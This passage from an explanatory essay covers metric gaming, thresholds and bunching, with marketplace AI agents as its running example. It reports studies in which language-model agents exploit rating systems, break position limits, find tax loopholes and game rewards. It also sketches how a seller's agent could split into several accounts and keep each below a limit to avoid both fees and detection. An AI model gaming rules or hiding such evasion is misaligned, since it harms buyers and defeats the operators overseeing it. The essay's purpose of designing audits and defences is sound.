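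|---|---|---|---|
| Number of poor people | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Sum of gaps below the line | 99 | 90 | 90 |
| Sum of squared gaps | 4,545 | 4,500 | 3,546 |

The three rows correspond to the best-known family of poverty measures, which James Foster, Joel Greer and Erik Thorbecke published in 1984 after Thorbecke and Greer had looked for a way to measure food poverty in Kenya. For each poor person, take the gap between their income y and the poverty line z as a share of the line, raise it to a power α, add up the results and divide by the whole population n:

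P = (1/n) × Σ ((z − y)/z)^α

With α = 0, every poor person counts as 1, so P is the share of people who are poor. P falls from 100% to 50% under the first plan and doesn't change under the second. With α = 1, P is the average gap, and the two plans give the same P. With α = 2, a person twice as far below the line counts four times as much, and P falls from 0.114 to 0.113 under the first plan and to 0.089 under the second. As α grows without limit, only the poorest person matters, as under the max-min objective.

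Squaring favours the poorest because a dollar reduces the squared gap more when the gap is large. One dollar cuts the squared gap of the person on $40 from 3,600 to 3,481, a drop of 119. For the person on $97, it cuts the squared gap from 9 to 4, a drop of 5.

A policy that harms the poorest can even lower the headcount. If the operator had no money to give, it could take $9 from the poorest person and hand it to the two nearest the line. The headcount would still fall to two, while the sum of squared gaps would rise to 5,661. *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality* describes a government in a similar position, which can reduce its headcount by letting a price rise. The higher price helps producers just below the line and hurts much poorer consumers. According to *Person Equivalent Headcount Measures of Poverty* (2015), policymakers know well that headcounts give them a reason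 to concentrate on the least poor.

Squared gaps have drawbacks too. Few people can picture a poverty level of 0.114, and *The Foster-Greer-Thorbecke Poverty Measures* (Foster, Greer and Thorbecke, 2010) acknowledges that such figures are meaningful mainly in comparison with one another. Also, if money goes to whoever has the largest gap, everyone below the line has a reason to understate their income, including people far below it.

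### Pupils near the pass mark

Schools have faced the same choice with teachers' time. Chicago began attaching consequences to pupils' test results in 1996, and the federal No Child Left Behind Act introduced a similar system in 2002. An hour of help might get a pupil who is two points short over the pass mark, but it won't raise the number of pupils who pass if it goes to someone thirty points short.

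*Left Behind By Design* (Neal and Schanzenbach, 2007) compared scores before and after the two reforms. Pupils in the middle of the range improved in reading and mathematics. The weakest pupils didn't improve in either subject, and the evidence for the strongest was mixed. Results for different grades suggested that the level of the pass mark determined which pupils got the teachers' time. Nobody recorded how teachers spent their time, so this is an inference from scores, but it is what we would expect from the incentive.

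The target did some good, because the middle pupils learned more. A market operator could get the same mixed result without anyone deciding to neglect the weakest sellers. If the operator trains its ranking software to maximise the number of sellers who earn a minimum income, the software will learn to send buyers to sellers just short of that income.

### How to measure bunching

People near a threshold also move themselves across it. This produces bunching, a pile-up of cases just on the favourable side, and economists use its size to estimate how strongly people respond to incentives. *Bunching* (Kleven, 2016) distinguishes kinks, where the slope of the schedule people face changes, from notches, where its level jumps.

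Suppose the operator takes 5% of a seller's first $10,000 of monthly sales and 10% of anything above that. The $10,000 threshold is a kink, because the fee rate doubles there but the total fee doesn't jump. If the operator instead takes 10% of all sales once they pass $10,000, the threshold is a notch, and one more dollar of sales raises the fee from $500 to about $1,000. *Buenas notches* (Slemrod, 2013) describes a notch in an American tax credit for retirement saving, where a couple whose income rose from $30,000 to $30,001 could lose $600.

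To measure bunching, an analyst counts sellers in narrow bands of monthly sales and fits a smooth curve to the counts, leaving out the bands around $10,000. The analyst then extends the curve across the omitted bands to estimate how many sellers would have been there without the limit. The excess mass is the number of sellers above that estimate.

At a kink, Emmanuel Saez's method turns this number into an elasticity, the percentage change in sales for each 1% change in what sellers keep. Suppose the curve predicts one seller for every $10 of sales, and the analyst finds 27 extra sellers at the limit. Those sellers must otherwise have sold up to $270 more than the limit, so the largest cut in sales was about 2.7%. Above the limit, sellers keep 90 cents of each dollar instead of 95, a drop of 5.3%. The elasticity is therefore about 0.5.

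A notch also leaves a hole on its unfavourable side. A seller with $10,000 in sales keeps $9,500 after the fee. At a 10% fee, the seller needs $10,556 in sales to keep the same amount, so nobody should choose to end the month between those two figures, even if the goods cost nothing to supply. In 2013, Henrik Kleven and Mazhar Waseem used this kind of range to measure friction, meaning whatever stops people from responding, such as inattention or fixed working hours. If the curve predicts 56 sellers in the range and 42 are still there, three-quarters of them did not respond. The hole extends above $10,556, and the analyst can find where it ends by assuming that the missing sellers are the ones in the pile-up.

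Frictions keep many people from adjusting their earnings in response to tax thresholds. *Frictions and taxpayer responses* (2020) examined 40 years of British tax thresholds and found that fewer than a quarter of employees bunched at notches, even where doing so would have given them more money and more free time.

The estimate depends on the curve. Some sellers may aim for $10,000 simply because it is a round number, so the analyst should check for a similar pile-up before the limit existed. *Misperceptions of Nonlinear Budget Sets* (Gelber, Jones and colleagues, 2025) finds that people mistake kinks for notches, which makes them look more responsive than they are. Slemrod reckons that at least half of the undergraduates starting his public finance course make this mistake about income tax, and that about a quarter still make it at the end.

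### Real changes and changes on paper

A pile-up at $10,000 could mean that sellers stopped selling, delayed some orders until the next month, or put the rest of their sales under another name. Only the first necessarily changes how much people buy and sell.

One way to tell these apart is to compare people who can easily misreport with people who can't. *Do Taxpayers Bunch at Kink Points?* (Saez, 2010) found clear bunching at the first kink of an American tax credit for low earners, but only among the self-employed, whom the tax office largely relies on to report their own income. Saez showed that a simple model of tax evasion could explain this. The British evidence makes the comparison less decisive, since employees may fail to bunch simply because they can't adjust their hours.

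Better evidence comes from a second measurement that nobody has a reason to fake, such as deliveries. Parcels stop leaving the warehouse if a seller really stops at $10,000, but keep going out from the same address if the seller has only changed accounts. The operator could also announce a change to the limit after a month's goods have shipped, so that any movement in that month's figures has to come from how sales were recorded.

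Real responses can be wasteful too. The United States taxes cars with high fuel consumption in steps, so a tiny improvement saves a lot of tax on a car just short of a lower-tax step and none on a car in the middle of a step. Slemrod reports that carmakers bunched on the low-tax side. He and James Sallee calculated that near the steps, carmakers saved an average of $4,720 in tax for each extra mile per gallon, though the benefit to society was about $800. Carmakers did improve those cars, but they spent more on the improvements than the improvements were worth.

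### Colombia's score of 47

In the 1990s Colombia began scoring families from 0 (poorest) to 100 on their housing, education, household makeup and access to utilities. Local governments ran the interviews used for scoring. In towns, people with a score of 47 or less could get subsidised health insurance. Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, analysed the records of about 18 million people.

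At first, many people thought an interview was enough to qualify, and the number of interviews rose sharply before mayoral elections. Some time after July 1997, the central government gave local officials the formula. From 1998, a sharp jump appeared in the distribution of scores exactly at 47, and it grew until 2003. National household surveys, in which nobody had anything to gain from a low score, showed no such jump.

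Camacho and Conover also searched for families with almost identical answers in the same place and month. They flagged about 415,000 people, 97% of whom scored below the cut-off, compared with half the people in a national survey. On one day, one municipality recorded interviews with roughly 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods, and all of them scored 31. When Camacho and Conover recalculated scores from the recorded answers, the results usually matched the official ones, so the cheats had mostly altered answers rather than final scores.

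The jump was larger where mayoral races were closer, which fits the suspicion that politicians traded scores for votes. Camacho and Conover also mention stories of families hiding possessions and borrowing children.

An estimate of bunching at 47 would have missed the 45,000 people with a score of 31. Someone who can write any answer doesn't need to stop just below the cut-off. Bunching at a cut-off therefore shows only part of the cheating, mostly by people who found it hard to move their score far.

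### One seller, four accounts

In the market with the notch at $10,000, a seller with monthly sales of $40,000 pays $4,000 in fees as one account, but only $2,000 if it splits into four accounts with sales of $10,000 each.

The split also distorts the operator's target. Suppose the market consists of two sellers with $40,000 each in sales and five with $4,000 each. Small sellers make 20% of sales, short of the promised 30%. If one of the large sellers splits into four accounts, the official share jumps to 60%, though the five real small sellers sell no more than before. An operator that has just announced a share twice its target may not check closely how it was reached.

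People split property and companies to stay under thresholds even without software. In Jerusalem, the yearly property tax per square metre was higher for flats of more than 120 square metres, and Slemrod repeats a story that some families bought two smaller adjoining flats and knocked down the wall between them. When Japan introduced a value-added tax with easier rules for small firms, Kazuki Onji found companies clustering just below the size limit, apparently because larger groups had incorporated their divisions separately.

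The extra work limits splitting among people, because four shops need four sets of listings and accounts, and somebody to answer four sets of messages. An agent can run copies of itself to do that work. In the example, the split saves $2,000 a month and requires three more accounts, so it pays unless each extra account costs over $667 a month to run.

Agents can also get closer to a limit than a shopkeeper who checks the books once a week and has to stop well short of it to be safe. An agent can check the running total before every sale and send the next order to whichever account has room, so if orders are about $25, each account can finish the month within $25 of the limit. British employees who missed an obvious gain may never have looked up the threshold, but an agent can read the fee schedule before every sale.

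An agent may not need to bring each account's sales exactly to the $10,000 limit. Five accounts with sales of $8,000 each save the same $2,000 in fees as four accounts at the limit, and they leave no bunching at $10,000 for an analyst to find.

### What experiments with AI agents have tested

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured whether agents built on language models bunch at a cut-off or split accounts to stay below one. In *LLM Economist*, Karten and colleagues gave simulated workers a tax schedule with US-style brackets. The workers reasoned about brackets, and one playing an entrepreneur worked out that it was in the 32% bracket and would keep 68% of its next dollar. But workers could choose only their hours, so they could not misreport or split their income. The share of workers in each bracket of pre-tax income stayed stable, but this is weak evidence about bunching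 because workers can bunch without leaving their bracket.

*When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026) tested whether eight models would break a position limit, a cap on how much a trader may hold. In one of its three settings, GPT-5.4 broke the limit 2% of the time and GPT-5.4-mini 92%. In another, none of the models did. So whether an agent respects a limit depends heavily on the model and the situation. But a count of violations would miss a seller that splits its accounts, because no single account breaks the limit.

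In *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) asked models to find ways of reducing American taxes, and one model found a strategy that seemed to be new. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) reports that models trained by trial and error to maximise a reward learned to exploit gaps in regulations without being told to. Splitting a shop into four accounts takes far less ingenuity than inventing a tax strategy, and an agent might do it when told only to "keep my fees low".

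The closest test of a cut-off used much simpler software. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (He, 2026) simulated markets of 80 firms that learned by trial and error how close to operate to a legal limit on risk. Under a vague rule, 36.7% of firms ended up just inside the limit. Under a precise, machine-readable rule, 41.1% did, and harm to consumers rose by about 15%. The share that looked close to the limit in the regulator's data rose much more, from 28.1% to 40.3%, because the precise rule also made such firms easier to see. An operator that replaces a vague standard with an exact limit should therefore expect its data to exaggerate the increase in bunching. The simulation used hand-picked costs and profits and changed several things at once, including how fast firms copied one another, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size.

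### Comparing the fixes

The table shows what the seller with $40,000 in sales would pay under several rules, before the expense of running extra accounts.

| Rule | Fee with one account | Fee after the best split | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notch at $10,000 | $4,000 | $2,000 (4 accounts) | $2,000 |
| 5% on the first $10,000, 10% on the rest | $3,500 | $2,000 (4 accounts) | $1,500 |
| Notch based on average sales over a year | $4,000 | $2,000 (4 accounts) | $2,000 |
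| Notch drawn at random between $8,000 and $12,000 | $4,000 | $2,000 (5 accounts) | $2,000 |
| Notch applied to all of a principal's accounts together | $4,000 | $4,000 | $0 |

A sliding scale removes the jump, so a seller at the limit has much less reason to turn customers away. The scale can be smoother than the two-step one in the table. In 2010, for example, the German income tax rate on the next euro rose steadily from 14% to 24% as income went from €8,004 to €13,469. But any scale on which the rate rises with sales still rewards splitting. Only a flat rate avoids this, but it gives small sellers no help.

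Averaging over time deals with sellers who move sales between months. Suppose a seller with steady monthly sales of $12,000 delays $2,000 of orders from March to April. It pays $500 for March and $1,400 for April instead of $1,200 twice, a saving of $500. The simulated builders in *The AI Economist* avoided tax in much the same way. With a yearly average, the seller gains nothing from the delay. But the average reacts slowly, so a seller whose business collapses in March may still count as large in the autumn.

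Random limits make it risky for sellers to aim just below the limit. If the operator draws the limit after the month ends, evenly between $8,000 and $12,000, a seller with $11,000 in sales has a three-in-four chance of ending up above it. The expected fee is then 8.75% of sales. A sliding scale that charges 8.75% at that level would give the same average result without a lottery. Under the lottery, a seller who does exactly the same business in March and April can pay twice as much in one month as in the other, which is hard to defend to the seller. Randomness didn't help much in He's simulation either. Harm to consumers was 0.177 with random audit margins and a check on actual harm, 0.179 without the random margins, and 0.197 without the check.

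Keeping a fixed limit secret is worse in one respect, because people can't plan for a rule they don't know or show that an official has misapplied it. In Colombia, there was no jump at 47 before the formula became public, which suggests that secrecy did restrain one kind of cheating. But the secrecy lasted about three years, and during that time politicians could exploit voters' confusion about who qualified. A formula that relies less on answers people can fake would also help, but it wouldn't stop a seller from splitting up genuine sales.

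Linking accounts to principals is the only fix in the table that removes the gain from splitting. The operator adds up the sales of every account that one principal controls and then applies the limit. The obvious way to link accounts is by verified identity, and shared bank accounts, stock and dispatch addresses can reveal links that a seller hasn't declared. Some mistakes are unavoidable, because two potters who share a kiln and a van may look like one business, and a large seller can put accounts in the names of cousins. The operator therefore needs a rule for what counts as control, such as who receives the profit, and a way for sellers like the potters to appeal.

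### Why keep thresholds at all

Despite these problems, a cut-off has advantages. A seller with $9,800 in sales can see from their own books that they qualify and can prove it if the operator disagrees. A score that combines twenty weighted factors is much harder to dispute. A cut-off also gives fewer people a reason to argue. Slemrod compares marks out of 100, which give every student a reason to argue, with letter grades, which give one only to students near a boundary, though those students argue harder.

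Some help also comes only in whole units, such as health insurance, which a family either has or doesn't. Checking a seller's documents takes about as much work for sales of $500 as for sales of $50,000, so it makes sense to excuse the smallest sellers entirely. Slemrod suggests that people also notice a clear line more readily than a gradual slope, though he admits there is little evidence on this.

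Thresholds also make some cheating visible. Researchers noticed a problem in Colombia from the jump at 47, because there is no reason for honest scores to cluster at one number. If benefits had tapered gradually from 30 to 60, officials could have lowered the same families' scores by a few points and left the distribution smooth.

A threshold is therefore more useful for deciding who qualifies for help than for measuring how well the help works. A hardship fund can reasonably pay only people below $100 a week. But if its managers earn a bonus for each person they lift above $100, someone on $40 will wait a long time, because people just below $100 are easier to lift over it. The operator should judge the managers by the squared gaps between people's incomes and $100, and check those incomes against a source the managers don't control.

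## Testing whether the metric still tracks welfare

The hardship fund has to check incomes against a source its managers don't control, and an operator can check any proxy the same way. Before launch, the operator looks for ways to raise the proxy that make nobody better off. After launch, it measures the welfare of a small sample of principals directly and checks whether that moves with the proxy.

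### Looking for the cheapest exploit

Suppose a marketplace plans to rank sellers by the share of buyers who rate them well. Its goal is to increase buyers' gains, as buyers judge them after using what they bought. The operator expects the ranking to help because honest sellers ship what they describe, buyers notice and rate them well, and a high rank then brings those sellers more orders. Writing out these steps makes the weak ones easier to find. A buyer may rate a lamp the day it arrives, before finding out how dim it is, and a seller can refund $2 in return for a good rating. The operator should also write down how much it expects buyers' gains to rise if ratings rise, because without a prediction it could call almost any later result a success.

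The next step is to test the metric with simulated sellers who can try to game it. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) simulates an online shop in which GPT-4o plays both buyers and sellers. Each seller chose how good its products were and how good to say they were, while buyers saw only the claim, the price and the seller's past ratings. Sellers exploited the rating system without being told to. They deceived buyers less when they could back a claim with a deposit, which went to the buyer if a challenge proved the claim false. If shipping a worse lamp saves a seller $6 and the deposit is $10, lying in a backed claim is profitable only when buyers challenge fewer than 60% of false claims. The paper also cites evidence that negative feedback about eBay sellers rises by 44% before they leave the site, so the simulation should include sellers who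 are about to quit.

Sellers with ordinary instructions may miss an exploit that a determined seller would find. In *Profit is the Red Team*, Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026) used a program to search for such exploits. It wrote variations on an attacker's prompt, played each one against a target agent, kept the most profitable and repeated. In one game, two agents split 100 and each had a cost of 30, so a deal created a surplus of 40. Before the search, attackers got about half of that surplus. Afterwards, they gained an average of 39.1 against GPT-5.2 and 65 against GPT-OSS-120B. An attacker gains 65 when the target accepts 5 of the 100, losing 25 on a deal it could have refused. Wang and colleagues then turned the successful attacks into short rules for the targets, and these rules stopped most of the attacks. To test a ranking, an operator could run the same search but keep the prompts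 that raise a seller's rank without raising the simulated buyers' true gains.

Testers have to keep trying new attacks even if the first ones mostly fail. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) tested the best of several market rules against six successive versions of a prompt for saboteurs. The first two versions did little harm because honest agents trusted the public ledger more than the saboteurs' claims, so a tester who stopped there would have passed the rule. The most effective attack cut honest agents' utility by 13.3%, partly by wasting their time with bait offers.

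The most useful result of such a test is the lowest price at which a seller can get a good rating it doesn't deserve. Suppose the cheapest way is to refund the buyer $2, while earning the rating honestly takes $3 of extra care. If a good rating brings a seller $2.50 in profit, sellers will buy ratings instead of earning them. The operator can ban such refunds, or reduce the weight of ratings until a good one is worth less than $2. If a new model could get an undeserved rating for 50 cents, sellers could profit from buying ratings again.

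### Simulations that flatter a rule

A simulation can also make a bad rule look good. Zhu and Chang (2026), in *When Guardrails Look Effective*, tested two rules for agents that sell hotel rooms. One stopped the agents from asking about a buyer's budget, and the other stopped them from forcing extras such as breakfast into the basic price. With the smallest of three models, the rules seemed to raise welfare by 87.4 units per buyer. But the agents under the rules had also used a different format for offers and a different procedure for choosing among them. Once Zhu and Chang gave every agent the same format and procedure, the gain shrank to 7.2. With the mid-sized model, a gain of 35.0 became a loss of 13.9.

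They also reran the four cases where the largest model had shown the biggest gains. The average gain fell from 229 to 37.6, with a 95% interval from −34.2 to 109.3. This is the regressional form of Goodhart's law occurring in the test itself, since the largest of many noisy results are partly due to luck.

Two scripted sellers show why the test has to count everyone's gains.

| Effect of the two rules on | Seller that charges all each buyer will pay | Seller that forces unwanted extras on buyers |
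|---|---|---|
| Buyers | +44.0 | +44.0 |
| Seller | −68.5 | −25.3 |
| Total welfare | −24.5 | +18.7 |

Zhu and Chang propose four checks before believing a simulated gain. The agents must respond to their incentives, the versions must differ only in the rule under test, the effect must exceed the variation between repeated runs, and the results must cover all sides. Their own study failed the first check. Sellers told to press harder for profit earned 33.8 on average, versus 57.5 under the standard instructions, though this could be chance because there were only three buyer profiles.

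It also helps to compare results with simple baselines. In their restaurant market, Bansal and colleagues calculated what customers would gain from the best possible choice, from the cheapest restaurant with the right menu, and from a random restaurant that met every requirement. If agents do badly from a full search but well from a list of good matches, the operator knows to fix the search first.

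### A welfare audit that pays nobody

No simulation includes everything that real sellers will try, so the operator needs a measure of welfare after launch. This can be expensive per person because it covers few people. There are three good ways to do it:

- **Rankings.** The auditor shows a buyer the lamp her agent bought, along with others on sale that day, and asks her to rank them at their prices.
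- **Later regret.** Three months after the purchase, the auditor asks whether she would buy the lamp again.
- **Randomised withdrawal.** The operator switches the service off for a random group for a month, compensates them, and compares how they fare with everyone else. If people mainly use the service because others do, as many students used TikTok, it has to switch off whole towns.

Sellers' ranks and managers' bonuses should not depend on the audit results, or the audit becomes another proxy. The auditor should draw the sample after the purchases, so that agents can't treat audited buyers better. The results still have to influence the rules, but that gives a single seller very little reason to cheat. If the audit covers 400 of 100,000 buyers, a buyer who gets special treatment from a seller has only a 0.4% chance of being in the sample.

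### When ratings rise 30% and welfare falls 5%

Suppose the marketplace launches its ranking, and over six months the share of good ratings rises from 60% to 78%, a relative increase of 30%. Before launch, the operator predicted in writing that a rise of this size would increase buyers' gains by 10%. The auditor interviewed 400 random buyers before the launch and another 400 after it. The average monthly gain fell from $20 in the first group to $19 in the second, a drop of 5%, and individual gains had a standard deviation of $12.

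The standard error of the change is 12 × √(1/400 + 1/400) ≈ $0.85. The 95% interval is 1.96 standard errors either side of −$1.

| Buyers in each sample | 95% interval for the change | As a share of $20 |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | −$2.66 to +$0.66 | −13% to +3% |
| 1,600 | −$1.83 to −$0.17 | −9% to −1% |

With 400 buyers in each sample, the operator can't be sure that welfare fell. But it can rule out the 10% gain it predicted, so the link it wrote down has failed. It should stop extending the ranking to more products, look at the sellers whose ratings rose most, and enlarge the sample. If 1,600 buyers in each sample give the same averages, it should go back to the old ranking until it finds the cause. It would need about 2,300 buyers in each sample to have an 80% chance of detecting a true fall of $1.

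The audit has to measure each buyer's total gain over the month, because the gain per purchase can fall while buyers become better off overall. For example, if the proxy is the number of sales, and sales rise 30% while the average gain per purchase falls 5%, buyers' total gain rises 23.5% (1.30 × 0.95 = 1.235).

In a comparison over time, a bad season can also look like a bad ranking. Keeping the old ranking in some randomly chosen towns and comparing them with the rest is safer. But buyers in the same town share sellers, so 1,600 interviews in four towns provide much less information than 1,600 spread over a hundred towns.

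### What satisfaction surveys miss

Satisfaction surveys would be much cheaper, but they can miss poor bargaining because buyers can't see what a better agent would have paid. In Project Deal, people with the weaker agent rated their deals just as fair as people with the stronger one did. Anthropic also reports that participants were enthusiastic and said they would pay for a similar service, so willingness to pay may be a poor measure of how well an agent bargains. If every agent in the market gets worse at once, buyers won't be able to tell even by comparing prices with friends.

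The auditor could check prices by sending a second agent to bargain for the same item without buying it. Practical Ecommerce suggests that merchants could judge their agents by average negotiated price instead of completed sales alone, and buyers' advocates could do the same.

### A scoring rule that expects gaming

An operator that knows how easily people can change each thing it measures can design the score to allow for this. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, tried this with 1,557 people in Kenya, where lenders use phone records to decide who gets a small loan. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from lending, so they built an app that recorded how participants used their phones and paid them according to what it predicted about them.

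In some weeks participants got a flat payment, which showed how they normally used their phones. In others, the app paid for a single randomly chosen behaviour, such as 12 shillings (about 12 cents) for each incoming call. This showed how easy each behaviour was to change, and texts were much easier to change than calls. In the last stage, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app predicted, for example, that they had a high income. Participants were randomly assigned either a standard formula or a robust one designed to account for gaming, and whether they saw the formula was also random.

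In the model, the amount a person changes a behaviour equals the reward per unit divided by the difficulty of changing it. The standard formula for income deducted 0.395 shillings for each text sent, and the difficulty of changing texts was 0.035, so a typical person would send about 11 fewer texts a week. The robust formula deducted only 0.107 shillings per text, which implies about 3 fewer, and relied partly on evening texts, which were harder to change. If everyone sent 11 fewer texts, adding a constant to the formula would correct for it, but people differ in how easily they can change their behaviour. Someone near the top in gaming ability found it twice as easy as someone near the bottom, so the score partly measured that ability instead of income.

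| Typical error, all predictions | Formula hidden | Formula shown |
|---|---|---|
| Standard formula | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Robust formula | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Showing people the standard formula raised its error by 23%. Switching to the robust formula and showing people that one instead raised the error by only 9.3%. When participants could see the formulas, the robust one was 11% more accurate, a difference that chance would rarely produce. For income alone, the evidence was too weak to tell whether the robust formula was more accurate.

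This is the best field evidence for any of these defences, but phone use explained under 3% of the variation in income to begin with. The participants were also people with a week to respond, while a seller's agent can try thousands of changes overnight and may find one that nobody thought to measure.

An operator could measure difficulty the same way, by paying a few sellers to change one thing at a time. It would be cheaper to ask people to guess the difficulty. In its appendix, *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026) uses its model to estimate that the error for income would have been $3.64 with formulas built from survey respondents' guesses, $3.59 with formulas built from measurements, and $3.88 with the standard formula. For intelligence, the guesses made no difference.

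### When to stop pushing

Optimizing a proxy sometimes helps only up to a point. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) trained software agents in small simulated worlds, using imperfect proxies for the true reward. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward first rose and then fell as the agents got better at earning the proxy reward.

Training on a proxy can eventually lower the true reward, and geometry shows why. Every way of behaving is a point in a space, and the proxy and the true reward are two directions in it. Training moves the point in the proxy's direction until it reaches a limit on what behaviour is possible, then moves it along that limit. Suppose this new path is at 65° to the proxy's direction, and the true reward's direction is at most 30° from the proxy's. In the worst case, the path is at 95° to the true reward's direction,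 and the true reward falls at any angle over 90°. The trainer should therefore stop once the path is at more than 60° to the proxy's direction. The trainer can observe when the path reaches 60°, because the proxy then rises half as fast as it could for the same change in behaviour.

This rule prevented every fall in the true reward in their experiments, but it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the kind of environment. It also relies on the assumed 30° angle between the proxy and the true reward. If the actual angle is larger, the guarantee no longer holds. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle with an expensive measure of the true goal, such as expert judgement. In a market, the audit would provide that measure.

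An operator deciding when to stop optimising the metric should watch the level of audited welfare rather than its correlation with the metric. If the metric's errors are normally distributed, welfare can keep rising while the correlation falls. Training often includes a penalty for moving far from the model's original behaviour, but Majka and El-Mhamdi cite a proof that this safeguard can fail when errors are heavy-tailed, because a small change in behaviour may earn an enormous score and do no good.

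A market operator can't stop sellers' agents from learning the way a trainer can stop training, so it can only control the reward. It could raise the weight of ratings in a few large steps, give the agents time to adapt after each, and take the next step only if the audit results have improved. It could also stop rewarding the proxy beyond the point where more of it is useful. For example, it could rank all sellers who reply within ten minutes equally, so that none gains by replying faster.

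### Several metrics, caps, rotation and secrecy

Using two metrics instead of one helps only if the operator combines them well. Suppose a seller can fake a point of ratings for 40 cents and a point on returns for $2. If the score is the average of the two, the cheapest way to add 10 points is to fake 20 points of ratings for $8. If the score is the lower of the two and they start level, the seller has to fake 10 points of each, which costs $24. But an honest seller's score then falls as far as their returns metric does after one unlucky month. Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest that combining proxies could weaken Goodhart's law, but leave this to future work. Metrics that come from the same buyers probably share errors, which averaging doesn't remove.

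Caps limit how much a single exploit can earn, as the 1,000-shilling maximum did in Kenya, unless one principal can open many accounts.

Rotation means changing the metric, either before or after sellers learn to game it. Many companies change it afterwards, by retraining their scoring software on recent data. In a simulation by Björkegren and colleagues, a standard formula had an error of 0.25 on past data and 4,198 once people responded to it. Retraining cut the error to 1,491, but the next retraining raised it to 4,215, and it was still fluctuating after a thousand rounds because each formula penalized the last trick and rewarded an older one. The robust formula had an error of 7. Björkegren and colleagues chose the numbers in this simulation to show how badly retraining can fail. In simulations based on the Kenyan data, retraining did almost as well as the robust formula after about four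 rounds, then got worse again.

An operator could instead pick one of four known metrics at random each month, but this would discourage gaming only among sellers who dislike risk. A seller who cares only about average profit would treat it like a score that gives each metric a quarter of the weight. A small seller with one shop probably dislikes risk, while a principal with a thousand accounts can ignore the luck of any single month. Random rotation would therefore mainly restrain small sellers, when large principals are the ones who need restraining.

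Secrecy worked in the Kenyan experiment, at least for a while, since the standard formula's error was much lower when participants couldn't see the formula. But people can work out hidden rules. Björkegren and colleagues cite a news report of a swindler who used 30 SIM cards to learn how a lender approved loans, took $30,000 in one day and vanished.

Secrecy also hurts people who would respond to a rule in useful ways. If the rule rewards accurate descriptions, a seller who can't see it may spend money on better photos instead. When participants couldn't see the formula, 38.5% of the estimated changes in behaviour went in the direction it rewarded, compared with 75.4% when they could, though most of these changes were too small to distinguish from chance. Sellers also can't plan around a secret rule or appeal against it, just as applicants can't with a secret eligibility limit.

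I would publish the scoring rule, build it from things that are hard to fake, and announce changes in advance. The operator can keep secret which buyers it audits and when, because an honest seller doesn't need to know either.

### Warning signs

| Warning sign | Likely failure | First check |
|---|---|---|
| The proxy rises while audited welfare stays flat or falls | The link between them has broken | Whether both cover the same people and months |
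| The proxy predicts welfare less well, but audited welfare is rising | Possibly harmless | Whether the gains continue among the top scorers |
| The top 1% of sellers do worse in the audit than the next 10% | The largest errors are winning | Audit the top sellers separately |
| Many sellers' scores jump within days | Agents are copying an exploit | What changed in their listings just before the jump |
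| Scores shift after a popular model is updated | The new model has different biases | Rerun the simulation with the new model |
| Satisfaction is steady while prices for the same item drift apart | Some buyers are overpaying without knowing | Compare prices by agent |
| Sales rise faster than the number of independent buyers | Wash trading | Who funded the new accounts |
| Sellers pile up just inside a limit | Bunching or split accounts | Which accounts share an owner |
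| Audited buyers return fewer goods than other buyers | Sellers can recognise the sample | Who knew the names, and when |
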